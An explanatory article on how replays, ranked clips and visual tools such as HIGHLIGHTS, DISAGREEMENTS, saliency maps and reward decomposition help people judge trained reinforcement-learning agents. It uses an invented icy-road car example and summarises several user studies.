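# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents after the fact with replays, ranked episodes and interactive visual tools

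## What a replay can tell a viewer about an agent

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial-intelligence research that aims to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Agents trained this way play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. Most of them use neural networks, which turn a situation into an action without producing an explanation.

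A direct way to learn what a reinforcement-learning agent can do is to watch recordings of it. There are soon too many to watch, so researchers have built tools that pick out clips, rank whole episodes, or add plots, text and answers to questions. It is harder than it may seem to establish whether these tools give users an accurate idea of the agent, and most of the evidence comes from games and small simulations.

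### Agents, policies and traces

Take a simulated car that has to reach the end of a short road with one bend in it. At each step the agent receives a state (position, speed, road surface) and picks one of two actions, drive on or brake. Every step costs 1 point of reward, arriving earns 10, and leaving the road costs 10. One run, from the start to arrival or crash, is an episode. The agent's policy is the learned rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, meaning the sum of rewards over an episode. (Most algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the example ignores.)

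Many agents learn estimates of future reward as well. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. The value function V(s) estimates the return from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. On the last straight, two steps from the end, driving on yields −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, while braking first wastes a step and yields 7. At the bend, braking leads to arrival in four steps, worth 6, and driving on sends the car off the road at once, worth −11. For a policy that takes the better action each time, V is 8 on the straight and 6 at the bend. The choice of action hardly matters on the straight, where the Q-values differ by 1, and matters a great deal at the bend, where they differ by 17. (Importance scores,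 which many tools use to pick clips, measure a gap of this kind.)

V and Q are the agent's estimates, so they can be wrong. A car that rarely drove on ice in training might log a value near 8 on an icy straight and leave the road a moment later.

A trace is the recorded data of one episode: the states, actions and rewards at every step, plus any internal values the tool can read out of the agent, such as V or the probability of each action. A replay is a trace played back for a person. It shows what the agent did, but mostly not why. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) gives two reasons for this: a trained agent does not reason about its future when it acts, and because rewards often arrive late, the action that decided an episode may have no reward attached to it. For example, braking at the bend earns the same −1 as any other step.

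Replay tools are post-hoc, meaning they are applied after training and do not change the policy. *TREX* (2026) contrasts post-hoc methods with intrinsic ones, which restrict the agent from the outset to a form people can read, such as a decision tree. Post-hoc methods let a developer keep a large, opaque network that performs well, but the viewer gets evidence about the policy and has to interpret it. Sequeira and Gervasio state that their video summaries are not themselves explanations.

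### From recording to judgement

Tools that look quite different on screen follow much the same steps. They record traces, score them, select or sort them by score, display the result, and leave the viewer to judge. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) followed these steps with a simulated highway car in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They recorded 10,000 time steps of driving and scored each state by how much the choice of action mattered there. They kept the top 10%, sorted those into ten clusters of similar states, and displayed the highest-scoring state from each cluster with the car's action. Participants then looked at nine traffic situations and said how likely they would be to take the wheel in each.

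*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) follows the same order with different scores. At each step, the toolkit uses the agent's learned models to compute several interestingness scores, such as confidence in the chosen action, and it then uses these scores to group whole traces. The evaluation was a computational study of agents and traces that did not test viewers, so the last step is missing.

Information can be lost or distorted when episodes are recorded, when clips are selected, and when viewers interpret them. An agent tries things out during training, so the logs contain many mistakes that the finished agent would no longer make. *DreamTest* (2026), which searches for situations in which a trained agent still fails, treats these outdated failure labels as a threat to evaluation and reruns each situation with the final agent. Sequeira and Gervasio likewise took their clips only from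 episodes played after training. Selection then discards most of the recording, including how often each kind of event occurred. Viewers fill in what is missing, and Sequeira and Gervasio warn that people may extrapolate an agent's behaviour beyond the clips and misjudge its overall performance.

### Five replays of an agent that fails on ice

Suppose the road is dry in 80% of episodes and the car always arrives, while in the other 20% the road is icy and the car always crashes. If a viewer watches five episodes picked at random, the chance that all five are successes is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. About one viewer in three would therefore see no crashes and have no reason to think about ice.

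Five clean replays are generally weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time would produce them about one time in twenty. The viewer of the 80% agent would have to watch fourteen random episodes to bring the chance of missing the ice below 5%, which is tedious but possible.

A viewer is unlikely to see a rare failure by watching a few random replays. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that it takes at least 1/ε random episodes to be confident that an agent's failure rate is below ε. Their simulated humanoid, trained to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so five random replays would have roughly a 0.005% chance of including a fall. When they trained a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous and tried those first, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes.

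So there is a strong case for choosing failures on purpose. If a tool selected the car's crashes, the viewer would see five clips of crashes on ice, and the weakness would be obvious. But the clips wouldn't show whether ice covered 2% of roads or 60%. They also wouldn't show whether the car crashed on dry roads too, because the tool might have happened to pick the icy cases. The viewer therefore needs to see a few dry-road episodes as well before blaming the ice.

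Published examples of real agents have this property. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built on the failures of a robot policy, reports that the policy succeeds in 77.2% of episodes on one set of 600 simulated tasks, close to the invented car's rate. It illustrates seven types of failure with one recorded example each. The paper states that the examples were picked for visibility and do not reflect how common each type is, and it gives the frequencies in a separate table. A reader who looked only at the examples would give all seven types equal weight.

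Frequencies lost in selecting episodes can be recovered if someone records the right probabilities. Uesato and colleagues weight each chosen episode by the probability of its starting condition in normal use, divided by the probability that the tester would choose it. Suppose a tester starts 80% of the car's runs on ice, although ice occurs only 20% of the time. Each icy run then counts as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of a run. If the car crashes on all 80 icy runs out of 100 and on none of the others, the 80 crashes count as 20, which gives the correct failure rate of 20%. A viewer can't do this calculation from clips alone because it requires knowing how often ice occurs in normal use. A caption giving the overall success rate and the share of icy roads would provide most of the missing information.

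Even viewers who see a representative sample of replays may underestimate how much rare events matter. Psychologists have found that people who learn odds from experience choose as if they gave too little weight to rare events, which *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* defines as those with less than a 20% chance. *Experience and rationality under risk* cites two early explanations of why these choices differ from choices based on stated odds: people rely on small samples, and they give more weight to recent outcomes. Watching replays is learning from experience in this sense. But the experiments used tasks such as monetary gambles, so it is a guess that the effect carries over to judgements about agents.

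### Three judgements and the records that check them

A viewer's beliefs about an agent's competence are about how good it is overall, where it fails, and which of two agents is better. Each of these can be checked against its own record, whereas "understanding the agent" is too vague to test. The table adds a second car, which succeeds in 70% of episodes whether the road is dry or icy.

| Competence judgement | Recorded fact that checks it | In the example |
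|---|---|---|
| How good is the agent overall? | Success rate or mean return over many test episodes | 80% for the first car |
| Where does it fail? | Failure rate in each condition or region | First car: 0% on dry roads, 100% on ice |
| Which of two agents is better? | Difference in success rate on the same mix of starting states | 80% against 70%, in favour of the first car |

Someone who has watched the first car crash five times on ice knows where it fails but may not know that it is the better car overall. Random replays are a poor way to compare the two. With five random episodes of each car, the first car looks better only about half the time, the two tie in 27% of cases, and the second car looks better in 23%. Which car is better also depends on how many of the roads are icy. If half are, the first car's success rate drops to 50% and the second car is better.

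In the highway study by Huang and colleagues, two policies had similar crash rates, one crashing about once every 700 time steps and the other about once every 640. But the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle, a difference that a summary statistic would not have shown.

In a study with the arcade game Frogger, where the player crosses a road and then a river, Sequeira and Gervasio decided in advance which data from the agent's play they would check each answer against. They asked viewers in which regions an agent needed more practice and compared the answers with its average number of deaths in each region. They also asked whether an agent could reach advanced levels and compared those answers with the average level it had reached.

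Questions like these are objective measures, because the agent's recorded behaviour or known goal settles which answer is correct. With a self-report measure, viewers rate their own understanding, trust, satisfaction or confidence. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that self-reports inform researchers about users' opinions and cannot show whether an explanation works for its purpose. They list several tasks that a researcher can mark instead:

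- predicting the agent's next action, which is easy to score but sometimes easy to guess, and of little use when an episode runs to thousands of actions;
- picking the agent's goal from a list, which requires several agents trained on different reward functions;
- naming its next sub-goal, for which nobody has an agreed definition of the right answer;
- saying what would have to change in a state for the agent to act differently.

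All of these fail as tests if the explanation already contains the answer.

Participants' ratings of an agent can show a weaker effect than their decisions about it, even in the same experiment. Huang and colleagues showed 60 participants two policies, one better than the other. One group saw selected critical states, another saw a minute of continuous driving, and the third saw randomly chosen states. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. That group's trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly. Other studies also collect both ratings and a measure of what participants can do. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants rated two ways of summarising a team of agents and answered questions about the team's behaviour,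 getting 4.25 of 6 right with the new method and 3.1 with the older one.

Some of the literature uses "objective" in a different sense. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the word to evaluations that rely only on outputs such as actions and accumulated rewards, without human feedback. These are computational studies and don't measure what viewers believe about an agent. Saulières counts only 55 papers with a user study among 238 in the field.

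### Who is watching

Whether a replay is good depends on what the viewer has to decide. End-users decide whether to rely on the agent, such as whether to ride in a self-driving car, hand over a task, or take back control. Huang and colleagues describe how people who trust a robot too little interfere needlessly and lose its benefit, while those who trust it too much expect it to behave correctly in situations it cannot handle. Developers decide what to repair, which might involve more training on certain situations, a different reward, or better sensors. Gyevnar and Towers note that an explanation designed for debugging will help a researcher but will not help an end-user calibrate trust. Many of the richer tools serve developers and researchers. Four of the five visual toolkits for inspecting policies that Saulières reviews target experts who debug.

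A page of crashes sorted by road surface is close to ideal for the developer of the icy-road car. The page exaggerates how often the car crashes, but this does the developer little harm. A commuter who saw the same page might refuse a car that would serve well for most of the year. The commuter needs to know how often the route freezes and how to recognize an icy road early enough to take the wheel.

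## Clips chosen by importance or disagreement

Developers and commuters both need a person or program to choose the clips they watch. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm (Amir and Amir, 2018) keeps the moments where the agent's choice of action seems to matter most. Amir and Amir compare its output to the videos that sports scouts use to judge a player, except that they wanted the clips to include failures too. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, as in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper about summarising agents in text.

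### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

The algorithm gives every state s an importance score, which is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values in that state:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Saulières traces this measure to work by Clouse in 1996. Before HIGHLIGHTS, researchers had used it to decide when a teaching agent should give its limited advice to a student agent.

Suppose the simulated car has a third action, turning, and meets two new states. In the first, a fallen tree blocks the road. Braking has a value of 6, turning 5, and driving on −11. In the second, the car reaches the turn-off to its destination. Turning has a value of 6, while driving on has a value of −4 and braking −5, because both miss the turn-off and force a long detour. The importance of the first state is 6 − (−11) = 17, and that of the second is 6 − (−5) = 11. If there is room for only one clip,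 HIGHLIGHTS keeps the one showing the fallen tree.

HIGHLIGHTS makes these comparisons while the agent plays. It runs a fixed number of simulations (50 in the experiments) and keeps a list of up to five of the best clips so far. At each step it scores the current state and adds it to the list if there is space. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring clip only if it scores higher.

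Each 40-state clip contains the important state, the 29 before it and the 10 after it. Amir and Amir include this context because a viewer learns little from one second of a car driving. To avoid overlapping clips, their algorithm considers no new state for 50 steps after choosing one.

This pause can make the algorithm miss important states. Suppose the car passes a moderately important state, which goes on the list, and reaches a far more important one 30 steps later. The algorithm skips the second state, and the clip of the first ends too early to show it. With 50 simulations there will usually be another chance to catch a similar state, but a rare event may occur only once.

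A larger problem is that the five most important states may be nearly identical. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant from the same paper, adds a check for diversity. Suppose the summary has room for two clips, the list holds the fallen tree (17) and the turn-off (11), and the car meets a second fallen tree with an importance of 16. Plain HIGHLIGHTS compares 16 with the lowest score on the list, drops the turn-off, and keeps both trees. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV first finds the clip on the list most similar to the new state, which is the first tree, and compares 16 with 17. Because 16 is lower, the second tree is left out and the turn-off stays. Finding the most similar clip requires a measure of distance between states, such as the Euclidean distance between lists of features.

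The check is better at preserving variety already on the list than at adding more. If the two trees had come first, the turn-off would have needed a higher score than the tree it more closely resembled, and its score of 11 would have been too low.

In Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that high-importance states were those right next to food or fairly close to a ghost, depending on the agent's task, and pointed out that these are not necessarily states a player should aim for. Clips chosen by importance therefore show opportunities and close calls, and a viewer may learn less from them about how the agent plans a route. Some researchers, including Sequeira and Gervasio, have widened the selection criteria, and others have added information such as heat maps to the clips.

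### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested the clips with a version of Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. An ordinary pellet is worth 10 points. A power pellet is worth 50 and briefly lets the player eat ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers trained one agent for 200 episodes, one for 400 and one for 2,000. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively, so the question of which agent was better had a correct answer.

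In the first experiment, 40 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. The clips didn't show the game score. Every participant compared all three pairs of agents with three kinds of summary:

- clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS;
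- the first clips from the agent's play, as if the viewer had watched until time ran out;
- clips drawn at random from the agent's play.

Participants chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with either alternative. Amir and Amir report the differences as odds ratios, the odds of a correct answer with one method divided by the odds with the other. The ratio was 12.09 against the first clips and 2.38 against random clips. For example, if 60% of answers were correct with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would put HIGHLIGHTS at about 78%.

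The first clips were particularly misleading for what should have been the easiest pair, the agents with 200 and 2,000 episodes of training. Amir and Amir suspect this was because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game. Many participants called its play risky when they explained their choice. HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the pair with 400 and 2,000 episodes. Participants found it hard to tell the two weaker agents apart with any summary, and easy to tell the weakest from the strongest even with random clips.

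The results were clearer in a second experiment with 48 people. HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three pairs of agents, with an overall odds ratio of 3.06, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did so with a ratio of 5.15. The diversity check made a significant difference only for the two weaker agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often explained this choice by citing a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

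These objective measures cover only whether participants could tell which of two agents is better. Participants did not have to estimate an agent's score or say where it fails. A participant could correctly prefer the agent with 2,732 points to the one with 2,262 and still think it was an excellent player, even though the third agent scored 1,000 points more.

 

Participants sometimes justified a choice by citing a single event, such as the weakest agent's capture, so Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also show how likely each situation is.

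Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. With the 400- and 2,000-episode agents in the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Confidence also didn't differ between the two methods in the second experiment, despite the large difference in accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't tell what a short summary has left out, so they may think they have seen enough.

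When participants compared two summaries of the same agent, they tended to rate HIGHLIGHTS as more helpful than the alternatives, but the difference was significant only for the strongest agent. This may be because the weaker agents had fewer skills to show. Amir and Amir also suggest that the algorithm chose worse clips for the weaker agents because their Q-values were less accurate.

### Critical states and the decision to take control

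Huang and colleagues used a similar idea, critical states, in their highway study, but they measured importance differently. In one of their two definitions, a state is critical if the best Q-value exceeds the average Q-value by more than a threshold. This gap measures how much worse it would be to act at random than to take the best action.

The change of formula can reverse a ranking. At the fallen tree, the values 6, 5 and −11 average 0, so the score is 6. At the turn-off, the values 6, −4 and −5 average −1, so the score is 7 and the turn-off ranks higher. One terrible action counts for less when the other options are fine. This is arguably an improvement, because Amir and Amir concede that their score may not make sense when an agent has many actions and would never consider the worst one.

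The other definition counts a state as critical when the policy has low entropy there. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. A policy that brakes 99% of the time and drives on 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, while a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit. This definition only works if the policy acts randomly when little is at stake. Ordinary training can produce a policy that picks one action almost every time, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness as well as return. They still found the Q-value definition more reliable in practice.

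The clips were also meant to help viewers compare the policy's critical states with their own sense of when driving is critical, and look for three kinds of error. The policy may treat a harmless situation as critical (a false positive), fail to treat a dangerous one as critical (a false negative), or recognise the danger and take the wrong action. A passenger who has seen the car stop correctly for red lights can let it handle the next one. If no clip showed a pedestrian crossing the road, the passenger should be ready to take over when one appears.

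Huang and colleagues first tested this reasoning with the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. (The paper's two trained policies were for driving, although Sequeira and Gervasio describe this as a study of two Pong policies.) They built sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one kind of error, and assigned 72 people to six groups. Five groups each saw a different set, and the sixth only read that the policy wins 95% of the time. Participants then rated their trust in the policy and said whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which were truly critical.

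Participants who saw the policy take a wrong action gave significantly lower ratings for trust, willingness to deploy the policy, and its ability to manage without their help. False positives and false negatives didn't significantly lower any of these ratings. Participants who saw these errors took control somewhat more often in the two critical situations, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11). Almost half of the participants who had seen the policy handle both critical situations correctly still chose to take control in them.

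The false-negative result matters most for anyone who relies on selected clips. Participants had to notice that a situation was missing, which would presumably be much harder in traffic than in Pong, where there are only a couple of obvious situations to keep in mind. Participants also had to say when they would intervene, which does measure their judgement about where an agent fails, but the correct answers came from the invented sets rather than from a real agent's recorded failures.

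The highway study used real policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. Only the people shown critical states could reliably tell the two apart. They were also less likely than the other two groups to take control from either policy. The clips made people trust both policies more, even the worse one. The statistical test pooled answers for seven critical situations, so it is good evidence that people could tell which policy was better, but weaker evidence that they knew where the worse one would fail.

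### Showing where two agents part

Separate summaries can be a poor way to compare two good agents. Suppose two cars both brake for fallen trees and differ only in how they drive on ice. If fallen trees have the highest importance for both, both summaries will show a car braking for a tree. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) address this with DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that looks for states where the two agents choose different actions and shows what each agent does next.

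One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step the algorithm looks up the action that the other agent, the disagreer, would take in the same state. When the two actions differ, the algorithm lets the disagreer play on from that state for a fixed number of steps and records the result. It then returns to that state and continues with the leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game the comparison covers.

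This usually produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm has to rank them. It scores each one by where the two agents end up:

1. Rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since two agents may use very different scales.
2. Take the last state that each agent reaches after the disagreement.
3. Value each of these states by adding the leader's highest rescaled Q-value there to the disagreer's.
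4. The score is the absolute difference between the two totals.

Suppose the two agents value the leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 1.7, and the disagreer's final state at 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7. The score is the difference, 1.0. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place, the score is 0. Amitai and Amir look at the end of the clip because the agents' Q-values at the moment of disagreement might indicate a serious conflict even when the disagreement has no consequences.

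The rule works less well when the agents disagree about which outcome is better. Suppose each agent values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. The two values for each state add up to 1.1, so the score is 0 even though the agents disagree strongly. A high score requires the agents to agree, on the whole, that one final state is better.

Amitai and Amir tested the method on three agents that played Frogger. An expert agent averaged 110,000 points, a second agent with half as much training averaged 50,000, and a third with limited vision of oncoming cars averaged 55,000. The researchers randomly assigned 74 people to see either DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS summaries, and asked them to pick the better agent in each of the three pairs. The HIGHLIGHTS group saw clips chosen by a later version of the score, the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. (This would be 1 for the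 fallen tree and 10 for the turn-off.)

The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs. An earlier version of the paper, Amitai and Amir's *I Don't Think So* (2021), reports effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) of 0.488 and 0.486 for the two comparisons with the expert, and 0.244 for the comparison between the other two agents. For right-or-wrong answers, this measure equals the difference between the two groups' success rates, so the DISAGREEMENTS group was ahead by about 49, 49 and 24 percentage points. At most about 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group could therefore have identified the expert in either comparison, roughly the rate expected from guessing, even though the expert scored at least twice as many points as its rivals.

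In their written explanations, several participants described the expert as indecisive, which may explain the result. Amitai and Amir attribute this impression to a single clip in which the frog hops back and forth between logs. That clip seems to have led people to the wrong answer, whereas one vivid clip in the Pac-Man study had helped people choose the better agent.

Some of the benefit of DISAGREEMENTS may have come from the side-by-side display rather than the choice of clips, because it showed both agents on the screen together while HIGHLIGHTS showed each in its own video. The average scores also come from only ten games per agent. That is probably enough to establish that the expert is better, but the difference between 55,000 and 50,000 is small for ten games, so the "correct" answer for that pair is less certain.

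A second study, with 45 people, used a simulated highway. The researchers trained three cars with different reward functions: one rewarded speed and a clear lane ahead, another rewarded distance from nearby vehicles, and the third rewarded speed and driving in the right-hand lane. Participants saw both kinds of summary and said which of two cars showed more of a given trait. This measure is objective, but it concerns the agents' goals rather than their competence.

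DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one of the two comparisons (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute most of this advantage to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car showed it only in the right-hand lane. In the other comparison, DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question, though not significantly. Some of its clips showed the clear-lane car on an empty stretch, where it could drive faster than the car meant to be the fast one. Neither study found a significant difference in participants' confidence or satisfaction, despite the large difference in accuracy in Frogger.

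### Dangers the agent has not learned

All of these methods rely on what the agent has learned about the consequences of its actions, so they can select the wrong clips if the agent is wrong about a danger. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem themselves, noting that low-quality agents in particular might assign little importance to states that people would consider important.

The icy-road car shows how bad this can get. Suppose it again has only its original two actions and learned its Q-values mostly on dry roads, but is now on an icy straight where it would arrive safely if it braked once.

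| State | Logged Q-values: drive on / brake | Logged gap | Actual returns: drive on / brake | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry straight | 8 / 7 | 1 | 8 / 7 | 1 |
| Dry bend | −11 / 6 | 17 | −11 / 6 | 17 |
| Icy straight | 8 / 7 | 1 | −11 / 7 | 18 |

HIGHLIGHTS would choose only dry bends for its five clips, and the car handles those correctly. The icy straight has the largest actual gap of the three states but ties for the smallest logged gap. Viewers would therefore see five clips of competent driving by a car that crashes on every icy road. If they watched five random episodes instead, about two in three viewers would see at least one crash, so random selection works better than HIGHLIGHTS in this case. HIGHLIGHTS might still include a crash by chance if the car reached the ice within ten steps of a bend.

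The example is invented, so it can't show how often real agents have this problem. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence by comparing a quick score of this kind with measured losses. They define the true criticality of a moment as the expected drop in return if the agent takes random actions for a certain number of steps and then goes back to its policy. To estimate it, they let the agent play on from that moment, replay the same moment many times with random actions, and average the difference. This requires too many simulations while the agent is operating, so they also use a quick score based on the gap between the best and worst actions.

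The two measures are only loosely related, and *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter paper on the same approach, describes significant noise in the relationship. Grushin and colleagues used the quick score to estimate a safety margin for each moment, meaning the number of random actions the agent could take before its expected loss passed a chosen limit. For one agent that played the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses, more than nine times what a random 5% would contain. The agent's own estimates therefore help identify danger, although slightly over half of the losses fell outside that 5%. Grushin and colleagues also point out that earlier tests of such scores mostly penalised false alarms and tended to ignore missed dangers.

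Ranking by true criticality would still place the icy straight below the dry one, which scores 0.5. On the ice, the car's own policy earns −11, while a random action earns −11 half the time and 7 the other half, for an average of −2. True criticality is therefore −11 − (−2) = −9. It is negative because the measure captures how much worse the car does when it departs from its policy, and here departing would help. A tool that looked for negative values would find the ice. A simpler check, which needs only the trace, is to compare the value of 8 that the car logged with the −11 it then earned.

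Using more than one agent can also help. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that the choice of clips does not depend on one agent. DISAGREEMENTS already compares two agents. If another car has learned to brake on ice, the two cars will choose different actions on the icy straight, and a few steps later one will be on the road and the other off it. The clip will get a high score as long as both cars assign a low value to being off the road. But two cars trained mostly on dry roads would probably both drive on, and the algorithm would record no disagreement.

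A third approach is to deliberately put the agent in unfamiliar situations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a small grid world of connected rooms. The agent always started in the same room during training, so even its most informative training clips might never show what it would do in the others. The researchers paused the agent partway through an episode, used a separate exploration policy to move it somewhere unusual, and recorded what the trained policy did from there.

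Participants watched ten clips of either random episodes, critical states or these unfamiliar starting points. They then did two tasks about the agent's behaviour in a room where it performs poorly. In one, they picked its real behaviour from three videos, and in the other, they predicted whether it would succeed. This test comes closer than the other experiments to measuring whether people know where an agent fails. Clips from unfamiliar starting points led to better scores than the other two kinds on only one of the tasks.

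Frost and colleagues hand-coded the exploration policy to cover every place the agent could reach, which is feasible in a small grid but would be much harder on a road network. They also expect their method to help little when the physics of the whole environment changes, as it would if every road froze. If the car's simulator had no ice, no starting point would reveal the weakness. The developer would already have to suspect that ice was a problem and add it to the simulator.

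## Adding heat maps, reward components or text to the clips

A clip of a car braking before a bend doesn't show which part of the scene triggered the braking, what reward the agent expected, or what would have happened if it had driven on. Researchers have added each of these to clips of the agent's selected moments, and have also tried replacing the clips with a written summary. They tested viewers with objective questions and collected self-reports, and the two often gave different results.

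### Heat maps of influential pixels

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image the agent receives, with the strongest colour on the pixels that most influenced its action. According to Saulières, most experiments with such maps use Atari games. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) added saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of Ms. Pac-Man.

Their maps use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the Q-value of the chosen action backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Suppose a neuron holds 6 points, and two neurons in the layer before it contributed 2 and 1 to its activation. The standard rule splits the 6 points in the same proportion, into 4 and 2. With this rule, the maps covered nearly every object in the maze, so in most of the image-processing layers Huber and colleagues gave all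 of a neuron's points to its largest contributor. This kept the colour mostly around Pac-Man.

A heat map can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. Researchers tested for this by replacing the learned weights with random ones, one layer after another, and measuring how much the maps changed. The maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those in the last layers, which turn the processed image into a value for each action. A map for turning left may therefore look much like a map for turning right.

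For the user study, the researchers trained three agents. One learned from the normal game score, one from rewards for eating power pellets only, and one from the normal score plus a penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers assigned 133 people from Mechanical Turk to four groups, which saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. Participants picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They then chose the better player from each pair of agents.

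The four groups let readers separate the effect of the clips from that of the maps. The object score in the table adds points for relevant objects, subtracts points for irrelevant ones, and is summed over the three agents.

| What participants saw | Correct choices of the better agent | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.50 |
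| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without heat maps, using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips instead of random ones raised the share of correct choices from 54% to 70% (p = 0.014) and the object score from 1.5 to 2.5 (p = 0.008). Adding heat maps had a smaller effect, raising the share of correct choices from 54% to 65% with random clips, which could be chance (p = 0.062), and by only one percentage point with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

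With random clips, the heat maps may have made people worse at picking the important objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given roughly p = 0.04. This is weak evidence of harm, because nobody had predicted it and it is a single result among several tests.

The maps looked more useful for the written descriptions. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). Huber and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues found a similar effect (p = 0.086). But the gain in Huber and colleagues' experiment came mainly from participants who wrote that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. The scoring key counted this answer as correct for all three agents, and the maps coloured that area. Gyevnar and Towers warn about this problem, where an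 explanation already contains the answer to the test.

Participants seem to have made little use of the maps. Fewer than one in three of their justifications mentioned the green highlighting when they analysed single agents, and even fewer did when they compared two. One reason may be that the colours shifted during the clip. Another is that people without AI training can misread the maps. Some people in the pilot studies thought an agent was good because its spread-out highlighting suggested that it considered more information, when it had not yet learned which information mattered.

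Among participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with heat maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3 in the comparison task, while those who saw the clips alone averaged 1.6. These groups had only four or five people each, so the result justifies little more than another study with developers. Huber and colleagues suggest that raw heat maps may be better suited to debugging than to end-users.

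When participants analysed single agents, adding maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random clips made no significant difference to their satisfaction either. The groups with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips gave significantly higher satisfaction ratings than those with random clips (3.63 against 3.17 out of 5 without maps).

### Splitting the expected reward

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, expected that viewers would find rewards easier to interpret than highlighted pixels. Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into one part for each source of reward. The agent learns a separate estimate Q꜀ for each source c, and adds the estimates together when it chooses an action:

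Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

The reward for the car with two actions has three components: a penalty for time taken, a reward for arriving and a penalty for leaving the road. At the dry bend, the car's Q-values split into these components as follows.

| Source of reward | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −1 |
| Arriving | 10 | 0 |
| Leaving the road | 0 | −10 |
| Total Q-value | 6 | −11 |

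The totals show only that braking is better by 17 points. The reward components show that braking loses 3 points for time but gains 10 for arriving and avoids losing 10 for leaving the road. On the dry straight, driving on is worth 8 and braking 7, and the whole difference comes from time.

Reward components can also reveal a mistaken estimate. On the icy straight, the car's estimate for driving on is 8, made up of −2 for time, 10 for arriving and 0 for leaving the road. A viewer who notices the ice and the zero can work out that the car has not learned the danger. But the viewer has to see this state first, and HIGHLIGHTS would not select it.

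Reward decomposition isn't strictly post hoc, because the network must be trained with a separate output for each source of reward. A developer can't simply add these outputs to an existing agent. However, the agent uses these outputs to choose its actions, whereas a saliency map is a reconstruction that may be wrong. Septon and colleagues checked that splitting the reward did not make their highway agent perform worse.

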